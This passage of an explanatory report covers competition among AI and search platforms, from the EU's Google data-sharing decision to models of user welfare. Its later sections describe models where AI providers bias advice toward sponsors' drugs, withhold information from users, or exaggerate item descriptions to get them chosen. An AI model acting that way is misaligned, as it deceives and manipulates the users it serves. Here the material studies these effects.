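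On July 16, 2026, the Commission adopted a binding decision on what Google must provide. Sharing must start from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), a press release that also covers the search decision. The main terms appear in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers:

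- AI chatbots with search functions can apply, as well as traditional search engines.
- Rivals receive data at least seven days after users enter their queries, for up to five years.
- The price normally reflects Google's extra costs of sharing, plus a reasonable return on the capital involved.
- Recipients may not train general-purpose AI models on the data or systematically copy Google's results.

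Google challenged the decision in court in late September and asked the court to suspend it, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A month later, licensing was still due to begin in January (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026).

The model cannot directly predict the effects of the EU scheme, because the two share data differently. In the model, both platforms see every reward immediately and at no charge. Under the EU scheme, only Google has to share data, which its rivals receive after a delay and with many details removed. Google's users could therefore explore on behalf of a rival's users, but not the reverse.

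The European Commission also expects the delay and the five-year limit to encourage recipients to build their own technology rather than rely on other companies' investment. The model leaves out this concern because its platforms collect data at no cost. *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* (Cong and Mayer, 2023) studies a model in which platforms set prices and pay to collect data. In that model, mandatory sharing reduces the dominant platform's power, but it also gives each platform less reason to collect data, because its rival will receive it too. Sharing can then leave platforms with less data in total.

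### How much extra search data is worth

The effect of data sharing depends on how much a service improves with more data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated this from Microsoft Bing's internal logs. They followed queries that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked on a result as searches and data accumulated. Clicks rose with the logarithm of the number of past queries, so each additional query helped less than the one before. Extending that curve to Google's volume of data, they predicted that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

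Allcott and colleagues combined this estimate with a field experiment on 2,354 desktop internet users, whose searches they tracked through a browser extension. Some Google users received $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. The reversal lowered Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a loss of about 9 points. From the two results, they predict that giving Bing Google's data would barely change market shares or consumers' welfare.

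They describe the data-sharing analysis as more speculative than the rest of their work because it depends on strong assumptions. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation. The estimate also applies to Bing, which already has a lot of data. If the same logarithmic curve held for a much smaller search engine, access to Google's data would improve its results more than Bing's.

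If the returns to data are this small, a data advantage explains little of why users stay with Google, and sharing data can do little to change that. The experiment suggests they stay because of unfamiliarity and inattention instead. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model includes neither, since its users know both algorithms and choose between them deliberately. Of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it afterwards, while only 1.2% of those simply asked to choose a search engine switched to Bing.

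## When does competition serve users in later models?

In the bandit model of the previous sections, platforms want as many users as possible, users know how both algorithms work, and the harm comes from users depending on one another's data. Later models change these features, and competition serves users better in some models than in others.

Several of these models are Jagadeesan's own. In her Berkeley dissertation, *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents* (2025), Jagadeesan argues that researchers usually evaluate a machine learning model as if it operated alone, so they miss what happens when models, companies and people respond to one another. She traces these effects to the participants' incentives and to how companies train their models. In a 2025 talk with the same title, she gave the example that training a model with more resources can worsen the performance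 of the market as a whole.

### Better models, worse service

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models users who differ in what they need and whose results don't depend on anyone else's data. All providers have the same information about each user and must predict the right answer for that user. Each provider wants to win as many users as possible. Users go to a provider whose answer is right for them, choosing at random if there are several. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that a single provider could achieve with the available information.

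Suppose there are three providers, and 60% of users need answer A while 40% need answer B. The providers know nothing else, so the Bayes risk is 40%. If all three gave answer A, each would get a third of the users, but one that switched to B would get 40%. In equilibrium, two providers give A and one gives B. Every user can find the right answer, so the error rate is zero.

Now suppose better models let the providers sort users into two groups of equal size. In the first group 40% need A, and in the second 80% do. The Bayes risk falls to 30%. In the first group, one provider still serves the minority. In the second, a provider that gave answer B would win only 20% of the group, less than the third it gets by giving A, so all three give A. No provider now serves the users in that group who need B, who make up a tenth of the whole population, so the error rate rises from zero to 10%.

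In general, with m equally reputable providers and two possible answers, it pays to serve a group's minority only if its share α is above 1/m. Proposition 2 gives the resulting error rate:

L = E[ α(x) × 1{α(x) < 1/m} ]

Here x is the information providers have about a user, and the last factor is 1 if the minority's share is below 1/m and 0 if it is above.

L is never higher than the Bayes risk, which is the average of α(x). In this version of the model, then, competition never leaves users worse off than a single provider that predicts as accurately as possible. In the example, competition still cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. But it can undo the benefit of improving the providers' models. Having more providers also helps. With six, the threshold would be one sixth, and one of them would serve the neglected 20%. With two equally reputable providers, both always give the majority's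 answer, so better models always help.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, treating each of 50,000 images as a user. Between three and eight simulated providers built simple linear classifiers on features from five older image-recognition networks, then took turns adjusting them to gain market share until the shares settled. In a task with two classes and three providers, users did better with features from VGG16 than with those from AlexNet, although VGG16 had a substantially higher Bayes risk. With five or eight providers, users did better with AlexNet than with the more accurate ResNet50, but with three or four they did better with ResNet50. In a task with ten classes, users did better with ResNet18 than with VGG16 at every number of providers tested, again despite ResNet18's substantially higher Bayes risk. The effect therefore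 appears with real images, although the users and their choices were simulated.

The benefit of variety depends on users knowing which provider is right for them, even though the providers can't tell. The paper's justification for this assumption is that users can try several providers. If users in the first example picked one of the three providers at random, about 47% would get the wrong answer, compared with 40% with one good provider.

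Users may also have access only to the models that platforms choose for them. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), platforms choose models from outside suppliers to maximize their market share. A model that suits a minority of users can then help them only if some platform finds it worth adopting.

### Safety demands and market entry

In the bandit model, a newcomer's lack of data makes it hard to win users from an incumbent. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, find that attention from regulators and the public can offset this disadvantage. An established company's unsafe outputs attract more of this attention, so it has to meet a stricter safety limit, which can reduce its performance.

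In this setup, each company fits a linear model to its data. One set of target outputs is best for performance and another is best for safety. Each company labels a share *a* of its data with the performance targets and the rest with the safety targets. It chooses *a* to perform as well as possible within its safety limit. The question is how much data the newcomer needs to perform at least as well as the incumbent.

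With unlimited data, a company's outputs are an average of the two targets, with weights a and 1 − a. Its performance error is then (1 − a)²D, where D is the mean squared difference between the targets. If the safety limit forces the incumbent to set a = 0.8, its error is 4% of D, and more data can't reduce it. A newcomer without a safety limit can set a = 1, and its error approaches zero as it gathers data. The paper's first theorem is that the newcomer therefore needs only a finite amount of data to overtake the incumbent. It needs more data if the two targets are more alike, because the safety limit then adds less to the incumbent's error.

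If the incumbent's data is also finite, the amount the newcomer needs grows in proportion to N^c, where N is the size of the incumbent's dataset. In settings based on language models, the exponent c falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as N increases. In the middle range, if the incumbent has 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. In the last range, more data gives the incumbent no further protection.

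Easier entry does not necessarily mean better service, however, because the newcomer may win by being less safe, and the comparison ignores any harm this causes. Jagadeesan and colleagues say they are measuring barriers to entry, not users' welfare. The newcomer's advantage also depends on having a looser safety limit than the incumbent. As the two limits approach each other, the amount of data a newcomer needs to match an incumbent with unlimited data grows without bound.

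### Providers who want to steer the user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, a user has to choose an action without knowing everything relevant to it, and several AI providers have useful information. The providers care about what the user does, not how many users they have. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its AI will respond at every point in a conversation. The user learns these rules, talks to the AIs and then acts.

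Their motivating example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system favors good treatment but also favors its sponsor's drug. To add some numbers, suppose there are three companies, and each values a prescription of its own drug at 0.3 on top of the patient's benefit. If the doctor always prescribes one of the three drugs, this bonus averages 0.1 across the companies, whichever drug it is. The average of the companies' goals then differs from the doctor's goal only by a constant, which doesn't affect which drug is best.

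Collina and colleagues call the general condition market alignment. It requires some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, to be within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, but no single provider's utility has to be close to the user's.

Theorem 1 compares the user's expected utility in equilibrium, V, with V*, the expected utility from talking to one perfectly aligned provider. The proof has four steps:

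1. Suppose one provider switched to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user could ignore all the others, and so would get at least V*.
2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by making this switch. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore no higher after the switch than before it.
3. That average tracks the user's utility to within ε. Leaving out the constant, it is at least V* − ε after the switch and at most V + ε before it.
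4. Hence V* − ε ≤ V + ε, so V is at least V* − 2ε.

Step 2 combines a separate switch by each provider, so it needs the theorem's further condition, that all these switches would lead to the same outcome. This holds if the aligned rule would let the user learn the best action, for example because any provider could pass on everything it knows. The same bound can also be proved without this condition for a user who evaluates all the AIs and then picks only the best one. That user would pick whichever provider switched to the aligned rule, so the outcome would be the same in each case.

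The guarantee relies on the providers' biases offsetting one another. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average bonus is 0.1 for any drug and zero for no drug. The best constant leaves ε at 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1. If each company instead gained 0.3 from a prescription of any drug, averaging would not reduce the bias, however many such companies competed. Then ε would be 0.15, and the doctor could lose up to 0.3.

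### Why the two results are compatible

This result is consistent with the bandit model, which also gives full alignment when there is only one user. In both models, a lone user loses nobody else's data by changing providers, so a single provider can change its behavior and immediately give that user the full benefit of an aligned service.

With many users, lock-in prevents this when data is separate, and free-riding does when it is shared.

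### Can a mixture of models match a person?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted mixture of AI models comes closer to a person's judgments than any one model does. In the first test, they told a language model to answer as an ordinary person and had it rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. Another model then reworded these instructions in 100 ways, and each version served as an imperfectly aligned AI. In the second test, they used 100 versions of a movie-rating prompt to estimate people's average ratings in the MovieLens dataset.

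| Dataset | Reduction in mean squared error, compared with the best single AI |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | About 52% |
| MovieLens | About 71% |

These figures are for mixtures of all 100 AIs with weights that add up to 1, fitted on some of the items and tested on others. A simple average did much worse, and on MovieLens it was less accurate than the best single AI. The third test used OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Across a wide range of questions, mixtures of nine language models approximated individual people's answers better than any single model did.

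The tests support the idea that errors can cancel, but they are weaker evidence about competition between companies. A language model played the "person" in the ETHICS test, and the AIs' errors came from differences in wording, not from commercial interests. The theorem as stated also requires a limit on the error in every case, and a mixture with a low average error can still be far off in some cases. According to the paper, the proof for a user who picks one AI needs this condition only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under the aligned rule. In the paper's simulations of a simplified version of that game, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

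### One model for everyone

The original theorem leaves open what happens when many users want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that the outcome depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

Collina and colleagues assume that each provider's utility is approximately a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. They also assume that, for each user, some combination of the providers' parts for that user, with no negative weights, approximates the user's own utility. If providers can personalize their models, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information common to all providers. In effect, providers compete separately for each user. Collina and colleagues compare this with a 1988 result by the economists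 Thisse and Vives, in which competition drives prices down to cost when firms can charge each customer a different price.

If each provider must offer the same model to everyone, the guarantee can fail. In one equilibrium, users get essentially no useful information from the models. A provider may withhold information that would help all users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. A stronger condition, that each provider's utility is itself a combination of users' utilities, restores the guarantee under some further assumptions. In a test on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the approximation errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one.

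Personalization would not solve the problems in the bandit model, since it would neither give a newcomer other users' data nor stop free-riding.

### Exaggerated descriptions

All these guarantees depend on users knowing what they are choosing. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) study what happens when users know less. They cite Jagadeesan's bandit paper for the point that competition between learning platforms need not align with users' interests. In their model, a software agent asks several platforms for recommendations on the user's behalf and compares their descriptions. Platforms want users to choose their items, especially items of high value to the user. They can't change the items, but they can exaggerate in their descriptions without penalty.

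If the agent takes descriptions at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum value of 1. The descriptions carry no information, so the agent in effect chooses at random. Suppose a user's original platform offers an item worth 0.7 and three others offer items worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Random choice gives the user 0.6 on average, so access to more platforms makes the user worse off even though one of them offers a better item.

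The remedy that Zheng and colleagues study is for the agent to keep a record of each platform's past exaggeration and subtract it from future claims. Platforms don't have to become honest for this to work, because the agent can correct for a steady exaggeration. But it learns an item's true value only after the user has consumed it. The authors prove that the user's average gain over staying with the original platform is at least

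G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν)

G is the gain that accurate descriptions would bring, n is the number of platforms, and T is the number of choices each user makes. Ψ depends on how quickly the agent updates its records and how random its choices are. δ is the most that any platform's exaggeration varies for a given user, and ν measures the randomness of choice. The second term shrinks as experience accumulates, but the third doesn't. Most of the experiments set ν to 0.1, which makes the third term 5δ, so the guarantee is worthless if δ is above 0.2.

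The experiments simulated 128 users making 4,096 choices each, with platforms that learned how much to exaggerate. In artificial markets with 2 to 32 platforms, users without credibility records did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform. With the records, users gained an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.039 to 0.058), though about a third of them still did worse than if they had stayed.

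The results were less favorable in markets built from Amazon listings for musical instruments. Using credibility records again gave better results than leaving descriptions uncorrected, but the final change relative to the original platform was between −0.016 and 0.0004, so there was no clear benefit. Exaggeration was only part of the reason, because even perfectly accurate descriptions would not have made users better off. With 16 platforms, the best available item was on average only 0.039 better than the original platform's, while randomness in the agent's choices reduced users' value by 0.046. These values measure how closely a product's text matched a simulated query, not whether a buyer was satisfied. With values from a model trained on customer ratings instead, the average gain was positive.

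### Different causes and the effect of more competitors

The table compares the models that measure users' welfare, which leaves out *Safety vs. Performance*.

| Model | What providers want | What users know | Why users can fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit model, separate data | More users | Both algorithms | Anyone who leaves alone loses the others' data |
| Bandit model, shared data | More users | Both algorithms | Each user prefers that others explore |
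| *Improved Bayes Risk* | More users | Which provider is right for them | All providers give the majority's answer |
| *Emergent Alignment* | To influence one user's action | Every conversation rule | Providers share a bias |
| *Personalization*, one model for everyone | To influence many users' actions | Every conversation rule | Providers withhold information because of how some users would act on it |
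| Zheng and colleagues | To have their valuable items chosen | Descriptions, and the true value of items already consumed | Exaggeration hides which items are better |

The effect of adding a competitor differs across these models because the causes differ. In *Improved Bayes Risk*, another provider increases the incentive to serve minorities. In *Emergent Alignment*, a newcomer can't weaken market alignment, because the weighted average can give it a weight of zero. It may improve alignment if its bias offsets the others'. The bandit model has only two platforms, but if platforms don't share data, a third would face the same obstacle as the second.

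In Zheng and colleagues' model, additional platforms can make the user worse off. One of their proofs uses a market in which the original platform has some value to the user, one other platform is worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing, though every platform claims to be worth 1. With 20 platforms and an original platform worth 0.5, the user averages at most 0.15 over the first ten choices, because the agent uses most of them to find out which platforms are worthless.
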